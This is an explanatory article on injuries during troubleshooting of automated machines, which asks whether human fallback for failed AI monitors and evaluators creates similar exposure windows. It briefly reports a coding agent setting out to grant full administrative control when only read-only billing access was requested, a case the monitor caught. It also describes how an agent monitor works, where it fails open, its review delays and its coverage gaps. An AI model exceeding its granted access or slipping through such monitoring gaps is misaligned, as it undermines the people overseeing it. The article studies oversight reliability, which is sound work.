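# Accidents during the troubleshooting of automated systems, and what they imply for human oversight of AI

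## What is troubleshooting of an automated system, and what are AI monitors and evaluators?

Troubleshooting an automated system means finding out why it has stopped or gone wrong, fixing the fault and restarting the system. Factories and warehouses have done this work for as long as they have had automatic machines. Companies now do related work with artificial intelligence (AI). They run automated checks on what their AI systems do, and people have to step in when a check breaks.

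In December 2015, a 45-year-old dock coordinator was working in the warehouse of a water bottling company in Washington State, where laser-guided driverless forklifts moved the pallets. One forklift stopped and sounded its alarm because its sensors had detected an obstacle. Investigators believe that the coordinator bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull away a strip of torn plastic wrap without first triggering the emergency stop. Once the strip was gone, the forklift automatically resumed its task, and the forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle. A colleague found him afterwards. This account comes from the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), which is based on preliminary data.

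By that account, nothing on the forklift had broken. Under the manufacturer's manual, workers had to trigger the emergency stop before clearing an obstacle, and somebody then had to reset the vehicle by hand. Without the emergency stop, the forklift could move as soon as the obstacle left the sensors' field, and the man was probably outside that field. Other employees said that plastic strips often set off the alarms, so clearing them was a familiar chore. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*, an article for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), advise employers to write the manufacturer's safety requirements into their own procedures. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, groups the death with others in which the robot still had power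 and nobody had properly shut it down or applied lockout (cutting off a machine's energy and locking it off).

### The parts of a stoppage

The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational safety, defines equipment as automated if it can start a movement or change its direction or function without a person directly intervening. *Normal running* is the time when it does so undisturbed. If the machine also loads and unloads itself, the operator does not need to stand near the moving parts during normal running, so designers can put a fence around them.

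A *disturbance* is an interruption of that running or a deviation from it, such as a jam, a misplaced part or a wrong sensor reading. It can be trivial, like the plastic strip. *Troubleshooting mode* is the period in which someone diagnoses, corrects or restarts the system after a disturbance. It includes the restart, although a worker may feel that the job is over once the obstacle is out. Maintenance overlaps with troubleshooting but is broader. Replacing a worn belt on schedule is only maintenance, but a mechanic who replaces it because the line has just jammed is also troubleshooting.

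An accident counts as an *automation accident* if the injury came from energy that an automatic machine was controlling or was supposed to control. The accident with the falling forks fits this definition, but a worker slipping on a wet floor beside the same forklift does not.

A *safeguard* is anything that prevents or limits harm. The forklift had several: the sensors that halted it, the alarm, a sign against standing under the raised forks, and the emergency stop. Only the sensors worked without anyone's help, and they covered only part of the space around the vehicle. The others depended on a person noticing, remembering or obeying them.

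*Human fallback* means that people take over a task that automation or a safeguard can no longer perform. The forklift could not remove plastic from its own forks, so a person had to. The sensors did not cover the area under the forks, so only his own caution could protect him from the machine while he was there. He had therefore taken over the sensors' job as well, probably without thinking of it that way.

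The period he spent there is an *exposure window*, a limited time in which a hazard is active and the usual safeguard is absent or weakened. The forklift was still powered, and he was where its sensors could not detect him. There would have been no exposure window if the forklift had been unpowered, because it could not have moved, or if its sensors had covered the place where he was.

Three more terms describe what happens when the safeguard itself breaks, which did not happen in this case. Suppose the forklift's sensor loses its signal. The sensor has *failed closed* if the vehicle halts, and *failed open* if it drives on. A manager might then keep the forklift working without the sensor and have a colleague walk beside it to shout warnings. The forklift would be running in *degraded mode*, with the colleague as a human fallback. Failing closed is often the safe choice, but someone will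 then approach the halted machine to find out what is wrong with it.

### Agents, monitors and evaluators

An *AI agent* is an AI model, usually one that generates text, connected to tools so that it can issue commands as well as write sentences. It reads a person's instructions, the files it has access to and the results of its earlier commands, then outputs the next command. Ordinary software carries out that command, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. The person who set the task is involved at the start and the end, and in between only if the software pauses to ask for approval. One example is Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. A user might ask it to set up read-only access to a firm's billing records, and it would issue the necessary commands on the firm's cloud account.

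An *AI monitor* is a program, often itself an AI model, that checks what an AI system does and flags or blocks harmful actions. In Claude Code's "auto mode", for example, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. According to *Choose a permission mode*, a page of Anthropic's manual for the product, fixed rules settle some actions at once, and most file reads and most edits inside the working folder pass without review. Nearly everything else goes to the monitor, which reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, including the one awaiting review. Anthropic removes the commands' output from what the monitor reads, so that hostile text planted in a web page or file cannot manipulate it directly.

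The monitor outputs a decision to allow or block an action, and the surrounding software enforces it. After a block, the agent normally tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions manually. People therefore have a mostly indirect role. They write the rules beforehand, can review blocked actions afterwards, and take over after repeated blocks. If nobody is available to approve an action during an unattended run, the action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of the task.

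The billing example is a real case, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Someone at Anthropic requested read-only billing access, and the agent set out to grant a role with full administrative control of the account. The monitor caught the mismatch before the agent could grant the role.

Like an interlock, which keeps a machine from moving while its gate is open, this monitor lets nothing happen until its check is complete. Other monitors work more like alarms. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) models a typical arrangement for agents that an AI company uses internally. The model was reconstructed from public documents, so it matches no particular company. Software logs what the agents do, an automated monitor flags suspicious cases, further filters and summaries reduce the material,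 and a human team with limited time examines a minority of cases in depth. By then the action may already have taken effect. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is adequate given how fast agents act. Such a monitor leaves some window of exposure even when it works properly, not only when it fails.

Monitors also make ordinary errors, missing harmful actions and flagging harmless ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on letting outside evaluators examine AI companies from within, proposes that these evaluators measure both kinds of error and how much of the agents' activity the monitor covers. In a pilot assessment at Anthropic, the evaluation organisation METR found that internal monitoring did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code and missed calls made by subagents (helper agents started by another agent). A standing gap like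 that is a weakness in the safeguard, possibly a serious one, but it is not an exposure window in the sense used here, because nobody would notice when it began and no repair is under way.

An *AI evaluator* is a test, including its software and graders, used to judge an AI system's abilities or conduct, often before release. (The word can also mean a person or firm that runs such tests, as it does in the previous paragraph.) A monitor checks actions as the system works, whereas an evaluator gives the system tasks or examines its past work. The test software reads the system's answers or the record of its actions, and a grader (a simple program, another AI model or a person) scores them. The resulting score or report has no effect until people act on it. Those people are typically staff at the developer, who must decide whether to release the model and under what restrictions.

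ExploitGym, for example, tests whether a model can find and exploit security vulnerabilities on its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If a model scored high, its developer would know that it needs stronger protections against misuse. Other evaluators measure how a model behaves. OpenAI ran its GPT-6 Astra model in a simulation on tasks from its own programmers' use of a coding agent, and counted how often the model's behaviour was flagged as seriously misaligned, meaning at odds with what its developers or users intended.

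An evaluator can also judge a monitor. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic took working sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade each for severity of harm, from 0 (a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company). A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic compared sessions under the monitor with sessions in which users had approved actions themselves, and the comparison informed a product decision. In a chain like this, a monitor can check an agent, an evaluator can judge the monitor, and people can decide what to do with the result.

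### When the checker breaks

The factory terms fit a failed monitor fairly well. Anthropic's error guide for Claude Code lists several ways the auto mode check can end without a usable answer. For instance, the monitoring model may be overloaded or unreachable, or its reply may be garbled. In these cases the action does not run, so the monitor fails closed. The guide advises users to retry and, if that keeps failing, to continue with read-only tasks and return to the blocked action later, which is a cautious degraded mode. If the conversation has grown too long for the monitor to process, an interactive session can use the simplest form of human fallback, an ordinary approval prompt where the user must judge the action alone.

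One check in the same product fails open. When a subagent finishes, the monitor reviews its whole history of actions before the main agent receives the results. If a separate safety filter refuses to process that review, Anthropic still delivers the results, with a warning that they are unreviewed and should be treated as untrusted. This leaves only a small gap in oversight, because the monitor also checked the subagent's actions one by one as it worked.

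Evaluator failures are harder to see. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) separates two questions about a check, whether it ran reliably on the intended piece of work and whether it can tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. A test that crashed or ran on an old version of the model fails the first. A grader that passes bad work fails the second, even though its software runs normally. The forklift's alarm alerted everyone in the warehouse, but a lenient grader produces a good score and no alarm, so people may rely on that score for weeks before any troubleshooting starts.

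Once the developer discovers the fault, they can fail closed by holding the release until the test works again, or fail open by going ahead without it. A middle option is human fallback, in which staff read the records themselves and make a judgment under the release deadline.

### Two claims

The first claim is that harm from automation occurs mainly during troubleshooting. The ILO Encyclopaedia states that accidents in automated manufacturing "occur primarily in the handling of disturbances affecting production." This is a claim about the share of accidents. To support the stronger claim that an hour of troubleshooting is more dangerous than an hour of normal running, one must also know how many hours people spend on each.

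The second claim is that human fallback for failed AI monitors or evaluators creates similar exposure windows. This is true only if two conditions hold. First, something hazardous must still be possible while the checker is out, because an agent can still act or a release is still going ahead. Second, the people who take over must protect less well than the checker did when it worked. If the software refuses every unchecked action, the outage causes a delay but no exposure window, though users who tire of the delay may switch the monitor off.

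The second claim does not follow from the first. A worker who clears a jam puts his body within reach of the machine, and the machine's own energy injures him. A user approving an agent's commands sits at a desk in no physical danger, and any harm falls on data, computer systems or other people. The forklift's sensors detected the obstacle and stopped the vehicle as intended, so that case does not involve a failed safeguard. Factory accident records could therefore prove the first claim without showing whether people standing in for an AI monitor do worse than the monitor, or for how long. Likewise, if the first claim were false and machine accidents were spread evenly over the working day, a tired engineer might still approve a disastrous command from an agent during a monitor outage.

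## Do accidents with automated machines concentrate in troubleshooting?

Records from the United States, South Korea, Sweden and Japan suggest that accidents with robots and other automated machines happen largely while someone is repairing, adjusting, clearing or programming them. The share that happens during troubleshooting is harder to determine because investigators in each country classified the work differently. The risk per hour of troubleshooting is even harder to estimate because almost no one has measured how much time people spend on it.

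### Robot deaths in the United States

The fullest record of robot deaths comes from Layne, who used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' register of work-related deaths. The register had no code for robots, so Layne searched the written account of each death for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017. In at least 32 of them, the robot hit or crushed the victim while moving under its own power.

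Layne then reread the accounts for signs of planned or emergency maintenance. Maintenance was under way in 24 of the 41 deaths (59%). The task was recorded in only 17 of those 24 accounts, and in 12 of them it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. At least 12 of the 41 deaths (29%) therefore occurred during troubleshooting in this wider sense. If the seven deaths with an unrecorded maintenance task also belong there, the figure rises to 19 (46%). Layne treats the shares as lower bounds because maintenance may have been under way in other cases without being recorded.

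The maintenance share rose from 8 of 19 deaths in 1992–2004 to 16 of 22 in 2005–2017. This may reflect better reporting rather than a growing danger, because the accounts became fuller over time and BLS greatly enlarged the space for them from 2011. The type of robot, which is unrelated to the victim's task, appears in 10 of the 19 earlier accounts and 20 of the 22 later ones. Eleven of the earlier accounts don't mention maintenance. If the writers left it out in six of those cases, the maintenance share was about the same in both periods. The later share of 73% may then be closer to the truth than the overall 59%, though it comes from only 22 deaths. The overall figure is also uncertain because the numbers are small, with a standard 95% interval of about 43% to 72%.

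### Accidents in Korea, Sweden and Japan

Injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide more data. In *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, Lee, Shin and Lim (2021) used labour ministry statistics and national safety agency reports to collect 369 accidents in which robots injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. They classified 43% of the accidents as occurring in maintenance, 11% in installation or preparation, and 46% "in operation".

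Lee and colleagues add that the accidents in operation involved "abnormal jobs", so the 46% is not clear evidence against the idea that normal running is the safe part. Their three typical examples are removing foreign matter without properly stopping the robot, checking whether products are in good order, and a robot starting suddenly while someone takes emergency measures.

Taken literally, this would mean that none of the 369 accidents happened during undisturbed production, which is hard to believe. Looking over finished products is routine work in many factories. Lee and colleagues do not say how many of the roughly 170 accidents in operation resembled each example, so troubleshooting may account for a large share of the Korean accidents, but the data do not establish that it does. They also note that their result agrees with an earlier analysis of 273 Korean accidents from 2011 to 2015,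 but those years fall within the period they studied, so the agreement adds little.

Swedish researchers studied this question more directly by counting accidents that happened while someone was correcting a disturbance in any kind of automated equipment, whatever the worker's job title. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, most such studies found that these made up between one-third and two-thirds of automation accidents. The range is wide partly because factories make different things and partly because researchers defined disturbances differently. Some counted only problems and stops in regular production, while others included problems during job setup.

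Jones (1986) reviewed the earliest surveys of robot accidents in a doctoral thesis at Imperial College London, *A Study of Safety and Production Problems and Safety Strategies*. Backström and Harms-Ringdahl had analysed 29 accidents in Sweden from 1979 to 1981 and found that 60% occurred while the operator was correcting the robot or the part it was working on. Jones extracted a corresponding figure of only 17% from Sugimoto's 1977 survey of 18 accidents in Japan. Jones did not consider the gap meaningful, because the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative, and the surveys classified accidents differently.

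Still, only two of Sugimoto's 18 accidents happened while the robot was doing its ordinary work. Six happened during programming, when a worker had to stand close to a live robot to teach it its movements, and three happened during manual control.

Later sources still rely on these old surveys. In *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tells its inspectors that many robot accidents occur during installation, testing, programming and maintenance rather than normal operation. OSHA attributes this to studies in Sweden and Japan and gives no figures. Layne cites OSHA when explaining why the large number of deaths during maintenance was not surprising. Together, the two sources add one new dataset, Layne's own, because OSHA's claim rests on the older studies.

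### Two sets of injury records from the United States

OSHA also requires employers to report severe injuries. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents among these reports for 2015–2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues also looked for patterns in the tasks, but their headline results don't give the share of accidents that happened during maintenance or troubleshooting, so they neither support nor weaken the claim that accidents concentrate there. Their request for more structured and detailed accident reports is still relevant, because Layne's apparent trend shows how much a result can depend on the length of a text field.

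Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) compiled a much larger collection in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*. They searched claims by keyword, had three reviewers read each possible case, and identified 1,076 robot-related claims. They classed 75.7% of these as collaborative, meaning the worker and robot shared a workspace for a job such as assembly, welding or handling materials. They classed only 3.2% as involving an autonomous or automatic robot, and could not classify the rest.

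This could weaken the pattern, because if three-quarters of the injured workers were beside a robot as part of their ordinary job, normal operation would be a large source of injuries. But Suresh and colleagues did not code whether anyone was doing maintenance, and a worwho clears a jam in a shared workspace would also count as collaborating. They worked from descriptions of one to three sentences. In a third of the claims they could not tell whether the robot had power, and in more than half they could not tell whether it stood in a cage.

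The Ohio claims also cover a different kind of harm from the deaths Layne counted. About 85% led to medical costs only, with at most seven days off work. A fifth were strains and similar injuries, for example from lifting parts, and a tenth were slips, trips and falls. In 202 claims the robot had no power. Many of these injuries are not automation accidents, because the energy that hurt the worker did not come from the machine. The claims are a good reason not to apply the share Layne found for deaths to everyday injuries, but they do not show that serious injuries happen mainly in normal production.

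### What counts as maintenance?

One of OSHA's example accidents could be classified in several ways. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot system was in automatic mode. The sensor then signalled the system to resume its program, and the robot struck the worker. A coder would file this under operation if they went by the machine's setting, or under maintenance or cleaning if they went by the worker's task. If they considered why the system was waiting, they might choose troubleshooting.

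A Japanese government survey that Jones reproduces has this problem throughout. The Ministry of Labour counted 11 robot accidents, two of them fatal, over about four and a half years at 190 plants, and labelled eight of them "during operation". But according to the descriptions, one of those eight involved a robot under repair, another happened when a colleague tripped the switch while a worker was servicing the robot, and in a third a worker was cleaning equipment within the robot's reach. In three others the worker was removing a badly made piece from a conveyor, picking up a fallen part during an adjustment, or blowing scrap off a lathe. The remaining two are hard to classify. The descriptions therefore put at least nine of the 11 accidents outside operation, compared with three according to the ministry's labels.

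Two Swedish studies probably classified many of the same accidents differently. Carlsson published a table of 36 robot accidents from 1979 to 1983, and Jones was fairly certain that it included all 29 of Backström and Harms-Ringdahl's cases. Backström and Harms-Ringdahl counted 60% of their cases, or about 17 accidents, as corrections, but Carlsson listed only 14 accidents under "adjustment in the course of operation". If Jones was right, Carlsson must have put at least three of those 17 under another heading, most likely "repair, programming, etc.", which holds 15.

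Counts of American deaths shift in the same way. The BLS code for people caught in running machinery "during maintenance, cleaning" applies to 11 of the 41 deaths Layne examined, whereas Layne found 24 by reading the accounts. Part of the difference arises because the code covers only people caught in machinery, so a mechanic hit by a robot arm or run over by a driverless vehicle falls under another heading.

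| Accidents | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| 41 US deaths (Layne) | 27%: official code for maintenance or cleaning | 59%: any maintenance in the written account |
| 369 Korean accidents (Lee and colleagues) | 43%: maintenance | 89%: adding "abnormal jobs" in operation |
| 36 Swedish accidents (Carlsson, in Jones) | 39%: adjustment during operation | 81%: adding repair and programming |
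| 11 Japanese accidents (Ministry of Labour, in Jones) | 27%: label other than "during operation" | 82%: adding cases whose description shows an intervention |

In each row, the broad definition at least doubles the share, but it also includes work that is not troubleshooting, such as scheduled servicing and programming a new task. The evidence therefore better supports the loose claim that most of these accidents happen when people intervene in a machine than the narrower claim that most happen while people are correcting a fault. The best figures for the narrower claim are still the Swedish one-third to two-thirds and Layne's 29% to 46%, which suggest that correcting faults accounts for a large share of these accidents, possibly most.

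### From a share to a rate

Turning these shares into an hourly risk also takes a measure of time. Let *p* be the share of accidents that happen during troubleshooting and *t* the share of working time that people spend on it. With *A* accidents in *H* hours, the accident rate during troubleshooting is *pA/tH*, and the rate during everything else is (1 − *p*)*A*/(1 − *t*)*H*. Dividing one by the other removes *A* and *H*:

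rate ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*t* / (1 − *t*)]

In Layne's data, 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance, so *p* is 0.585. If maintenance takes up 5% of working time (*t*), an hour of it carries about 27 times the risk of death of an hour of other work. If *t* is 20%, it carries about 5.6 times the risk. Both values of *t* are assumptions, since Layne had no data on working time. The hourly risks would be equal only if maintenance took up 58.5% of working time.

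Because 0.585 is a share for maintenance as a whole, it is worth trying narrower and wider values for *p*.

| Share of accidents (*p*) | Ratio if *t* = 5% (assumed) | Ratio if *t* = 20% (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| 29% (US deaths with a named troubleshooting task) | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 33% (low end of the Swedish range) | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| 58.5% (US deaths during any maintenance) | 27 | 5.6 |
| 67% (high end of the Swedish range) | 38 | 8.0 |

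The ratio stays above one throughout, so the extra danger would disappear only if troubleshooting took up an implausible amount of time. But the ratio ranges from less than two to almost forty, and any single figure depends mostly on a guess about how much time is spent troubleshooting.

Jones collected records of some 5,600 production interruptions on six robot systems in four factories, which allow a rough check on that guess. Problems with the robots themselves stopped production for 8.6% of production time and made up 41.4% of all downtime. Total downtime was therefore about 21% of production time, much closer to the assumed 20% than to 5%. The same calculation for each system gives between 13% and 31%.

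However, downtime is a poor measure of troubleshooting time. A stopped line may wait an hour for a spare part with nobody near it. A worker may also reach in to straighten a part without stopping the line, and that dangerous work would not count as downtime. The downtime data also come from early robots. Combining them with later American deaths gives a ratio of about 5.4, but the two figures come from different machines, countries and decades.

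The ratio can also be high when the risk on each occasion is low. More than 90% of the interruptions in Jones's records caused no damage or were unlikely to cause any. Jones classified only the interruptions themselves, and warned that what people did afterwards could still be hazardous. Even so, factories have thousands of stoppages without an injury, which may be one reason the work comes to feel safe.

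### Accidents per worker

A few Swedish studies do relate accidents to the number of people exposed. In vehicle manufacturing, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia, machine operators had 15 automation accidents per 1,000 workers a year and maintenance workers had 6, the reverse of what their job titles might suggest.

This is because Swedish factories expected operators to deal with disturbances themselves. Operators and other production workers made up 82% of the people injured by automated machines in the same study. Other studies find that maintenance workers are hurt more often, partly because some companies elsewhere do not let operators enter the machining area, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia. The figures are therefore consistent with troubleshooting being the dangerous task, whoever does it.

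The figures of 15 and 6 do not prove this, because they count accidents per person, not per hour of a given task. A mechanic could spend a whole shift inside a machine with its power locked off and be fairly safe, while an operator who reaches past a guard for a few seconds, twenty times a day, could be at considerable risk. Operators might also have more accidents because they spend more of the day near automated equipment.

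Two other Swedish publications have similar findings on who gets hurt, but they do not fill this gap. Backström (1996), in *Accident risk and safety protection in automated production*, used the injury reports that Swedish employers must file and also found more automation accidents per person among operators than among other groups. Backström and Döös (1997), in *Absolute and relative frequencies of automation accidents at different kinds of equipment*, followed 21 plants for two years. They estimated that 3% of the operators of automated equipment had such an accident each year, or 30 per 1,000, which is twice the figure from vehicle manufacturing. The difference may come from the mix of plants, or from whether the researchers counted all operators or only those who worked with automated equipment.

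To get a true rate, someone would have to time the work, which is feasible. Jones describes a Swedish study, reported by Nicolaisen, in which observers spent 14 days at eight workplaces with robots and noted 24 critical situations, most of them harmless. In 18 of the 24, the robot came close to a person or touched one. If the observers had also recorded how long people spent clearing faults and how long they spent on everything else, the study would have provided the missing *t*.

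Engineers in refineries and chemical plants often make a similar claim, that start-up and shutdown take up a small part of the year but account for a large part of the serious accidents. The factory data don't cover such plants, so they can't confirm or refute this. The meaning of any percentage quoted for it also depends on how much of the operating time these periods take up. If half of a plant's accidents happen during start-up and shutdown, those hours are 19 times as dangerous as the rest when they make up 5% of operating time, and no more dangerous when they make up half. Even an accurate figure would be only weak evidence about troubleshooting, because plants also start up and shut down for planned reasons, such as scheduled maintenance.

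### Do fences create the pattern?

All of these shares are hard to interpret, because a high share for troubleshooting could be a sign that the fences work. If fences keep people away from the machines during normal running, nearly all the remaining accidents must happen when somebody goes in.

Suppose, for example, that a production line injures ten people a year in normal running and ten while they clear jams. The company then builds a fence that prevents nine of the ten injuries in normal running but none of the injuries from clearing jams. Total injuries fall from 20 to 11, but the share that happens while clearing jams rises from 50% to 91%. The ratio of the injury rate while clearing jams to the rate in normal running rises tenfold, even though clearing a jam is as dangerous as before.

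Something like this may have happened in the United States. Robot deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years that Layne examined, while the number of robots grew, so deaths per robot probably fell. Deaths with no mention of maintenance dropped from 11 in the first half to six in the second, as expected if fences were improving. But deaths during maintenance doubled from eight to 16, which better fences alone would not cause. More robots needing attention or the longer written accounts could explain the rise, but the data are too limited to distinguish these explanations.

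The objection holds for some conclusions. A high share of accidents during troubleshooting does not show that automation has made work more dangerous overall, and a rising share does not show that troubleshooting is becoming more dangerous. A factory where 90% of accidents happen during troubleshooting may be safer than one where 40% do.

The danger in troubleshooting is real even if its share of accidents is high only because everything else has become safe. The imaginary line still injures 11 people, ten of them while clearing jams, so a better fence around normal running could save at most one more. The reason for the high share hardly matters to a company deciding where to spend its next safety budget. A fence also cannot protect someone who has to work inside it, and the machine cannot always be switched off. In *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, an article from the Association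 for Advancing Automation, the robot industry's trade body, a contributor named Taubitz guesses that about 95% of maintenance tasks after a breakdown need the power on at some point.

The objection leaves open whether correcting a fault is dangerous in itself or only because it brings people close to a machine they otherwise avoid. Accident data from fenced machines cannot settle this, because almost nobody stands beside them during normal operation. Data from collaborative robots could, because people work next to them during normal operation too. If troubleshooting still had a higher accident rate there, being close to the machine could not be the whole explanation. The 815 collaborative robot claims from Ohio could help test this, but researchers would first need to find out what each worker was doing when injured and how many hours workers spent on each activity.

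## Why does correcting a fault put people in danger?

Clearing a jam by hand is dangerous partly because the person has to go close to the machine. The machine also often still has power, and the correction itself may start it moving.

In a study of how automation accidents unfold, Backström identified three conditions that must all hold before a moving part can injure someone: a person is in the machine's zone of movement, the machine moves, and no safety device prevents either. When a fenced line runs normally, the machine moves but the zone is empty. Lockout prevents movement while someone is in the zone for a repair.

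A disturbance can bring about all three conditions. Suppose an automatic press stops because a part has arrived crooked and a sensor does not detect it in its place. An operator goes in to straighten the part, which meets the first condition. The press still has power and its program has halted just before the next stroke, so a single signal would start the stroke and meet the second. The third depends on how the operator got in. If opening the gate cut the power, the operator is safe. But the operator may have reached over the fence or disabled the gate switch to watch the press move, or the factory may never have fitted a fence.

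Faults also tend to occur where the moving parts are. In *La sécurité des machines automatisées*, a report for Quebec's occupational safety research institute, Chinniah and Champoux (2008) write that 90 to 95% of hardware faults in automated installations occur outside the programmable controller, the industrial computer that runs the machine's sequence. Most are in the sensors, the motors and cylinders that produce movement, or their connections, so someone usually has to go to the machine to find the fault. Backström found that injuries occurred most often in the equipment that conveys and handles workpieces, which is also where parts get stuck.

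### Two common sequences

According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, the most common task in accidents that followed a disturbance was freeing a stuck work piece or straightening a misplaced one.

Correcting a fault can restart the machine. When a person frees a stuck part, it moves into its proper position, where a sensor detects it. This gives the controller the signal it lacked, and it starts the next movement while the person's hand is still inside. The forklift death in Washington State followed the same pattern.

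Correcting a fault can start a machine indirectly. Chinniah and Champoux summarise the official investigation of a death in a Quebec concrete products factory in October 2005. A row of paving stones had slid from one board to another on an automated palletiser, a machine that stacks goods for transport. A worker went under the machine's gripper to put the stones back. A lever that detected boards on the conveyor feeding the palletiser had stuck, and he pushed it down. That signalled the controller to lower the gripper, which crushed him. A light beam should have protected the area, but someone had disabled it. The investigators also blamed a dangerous method of removing the stones and a lack of training about the hazards.

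In the other sequence, the machine moves before the person has freed or repositioned the part. The person either didn't expect it to move or expected a slower or less forceful movement. In a Quebec plastics factory in 1984, for example, a team leader was checking an injection press that had stopped. He opened the guard to dislodge plastic stuck in the mould's channels, and the mould closed on his finger.

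Sometimes the person's own body triggers a machine's movement. Dei Svaldi and Charpentier (2004), in *Une étude des accidents en automatisme*, analysed 457 automation accidents from a French database of serious cases. In one, a 22-year-old worker entered the enclosure of a turntable while the equipment was still in automatic mode. He was there to clean a malfunctioning cell, apparently a light sensor. A chain caught his cleaning rag. As he tried to pull it free, his arm crossed a light beam that triggered the unloading movement, and the chain drew in his fingers.

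*The technical genesis of machine failures leading to occupational accidents* (Backström and Döös, 1997) reports that in nearly a third of 64 automation accidents involving a machine failure, a part got stuck, the machine stopped and someone was injured while correcting the problem. In other accidents, people were tracing a simple fault, freeing a jammed part of the machine itself, arranging a restart or triggering a sensor by hand. Triggering a sensor is especially risky because the person deliberately supplies the signal that the machine lacks.

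The two sequences call for different protection. If the machine can restart only when somebody outside the danger zone presses a button, freeing the part will not start it. That rule offers less protection against movement from other causes, such as trapped air pressure or a colleague at the controls. Only removing the energy or physically blocking the moving part protects against both.

### Why the movement is unexpected

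The ILO Encyclopaedia cites a Swedish study of 177 automation accidents in which an "unexpected start" of part of a machine caused the injury in 84% of cases. Most of the machines were not malfunctioning when they hurt people. Technical problems led to 75 to 85% of automation accidents in the studies that examined them, but a technical failure, such as a machine moving although its control is set to stop, was the direct source of the energy that caused the injury in only about a tenth.

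Together, these figures suggest that in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the accidents, a technical problem contributed but did not directly cause the harmful movement. Usually the person went to the machine because of the problem, and the machine then moved as its program and wiring dictated. The French data are consistent with this. Dei Svaldi and Charpentier classified the equipment as apparently working normally in 71% of their cases and as operating at the wrong moment in 20%. Their database is a selection of serious accidents, so the exact shares may not hold for accidents in general.

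The machine's start is unexpected because the person cannot see what state it is in. A machine that has paused until a part arrives may look exactly like one that is switched off. Its controller may have stored a start signal from before the stoppage, or air pressure may have built up behind a jammed cylinder. If a technician has changed the program without recording the change, even an experienced operator will predict the wrong movement.

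One of the French victims was a 50-year-old maintenance mechanic who was checking a new system for moving car bodies. During a stoppage, he walked between two of its carriages to help colleagues, and the system restarted and crushed him. In a Quebec paper mill in 2004, a mechanic had almost finished repairing an automatically controlled stop, a device that blocks the path of material. He opened a valve behind the stop to restore its air supply, and it retracted and trapped him by the shoulders, seriously injuring him.

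Neither man was freeing a work piece, but as in the two common sequences, a motionless machine was about to move and the person nearby had no good way to tell. The problem is worse when several machines work together, because the signal that starts one may come from another further down the line. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, most operators of such linked machines have experienced unexpected movements.

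Swedish researchers looked more closely at the technical problems in 28 accidents and found that jammed, defective or worn-out components were the most frequent cause. They traced only two cases to a programming error and one to electromagnetic interference.

### Known faults, hurry and poor access

In 17 of those 28 accidents, the fault had been present for some time and nobody had corrected it. Only five involved a fault that had never appeared before. Some faults had returned after a repair, and others dated from the equipment's installation. In most cases, then, the factory had a chance to remove the reason for reaching into the machine before anyone was hurt.

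People also deal with a fault differently when it keeps recurring. Suppose a part sticks ten times in a shift, and a full shutdown and restart takes five minutes. Following the procedure every time would stop production for 50 minutes, while reaching in takes a few seconds and nearly always works. After a few weeks, people on that line routinely clear jams by reaching in.

Chinniah and Champoux list the rarity of breakdowns among the factors in automation accidents, because a rare breakdown puts people in a situation they have not met before. They also mention operators who have taken on maintenance duties without learning enough about how the machine works. Such an operator may know how to clear the usual jam but not what else the machine could do.

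In *Accident risks in disturbance recovery in an automated batch‐production system*, Toulouse (2002) studied the pressures on people who correct faults by interviewing workers at an industrial bakery with an automated bread line. The main sources of risk were poor access to the equipment and the need to act quickly to avoid stopping production or damaging material. Delay matters in a bakery because dough keeps rising and bread keeps baking while somebody looks for the fault. Interviews cannot measure how much each pressure adds to the risk, but they can identify reasons for a shortcut that an accident form would miss.

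Poor access and hurry make each other worse. Designers often design guards for normal production, when nobody needs to reach the middle of the line. A worker who has to walk round a long fence, unlock a gate and restart several machines loses more time than one who can reach the fault directly. The bakery introduced measures to reduce disturbances and accident risks, but Toulouse found that the choice of measures seemed to depend on what managers and operators regarded as a disturbance. If managers count only long stoppages, they may never see a reason to fix a jam that operators clear in ten seconds.

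Under these pressures, operators can come to see a safeguard as an obstacle to getting the line running. They had disengaged or circumvented a safety device in 12 of 75 Swedish automation accidents (16%). The ILO Encyclopaedia attributes this largely to ambitious operators who would no longer accept disturbances or the delay of correcting them according to instructions. The other 63 accidents involved no recorded bypass, so a rule against bypassing would not have prevented most of the accidents, even if everyone had obeyed it.

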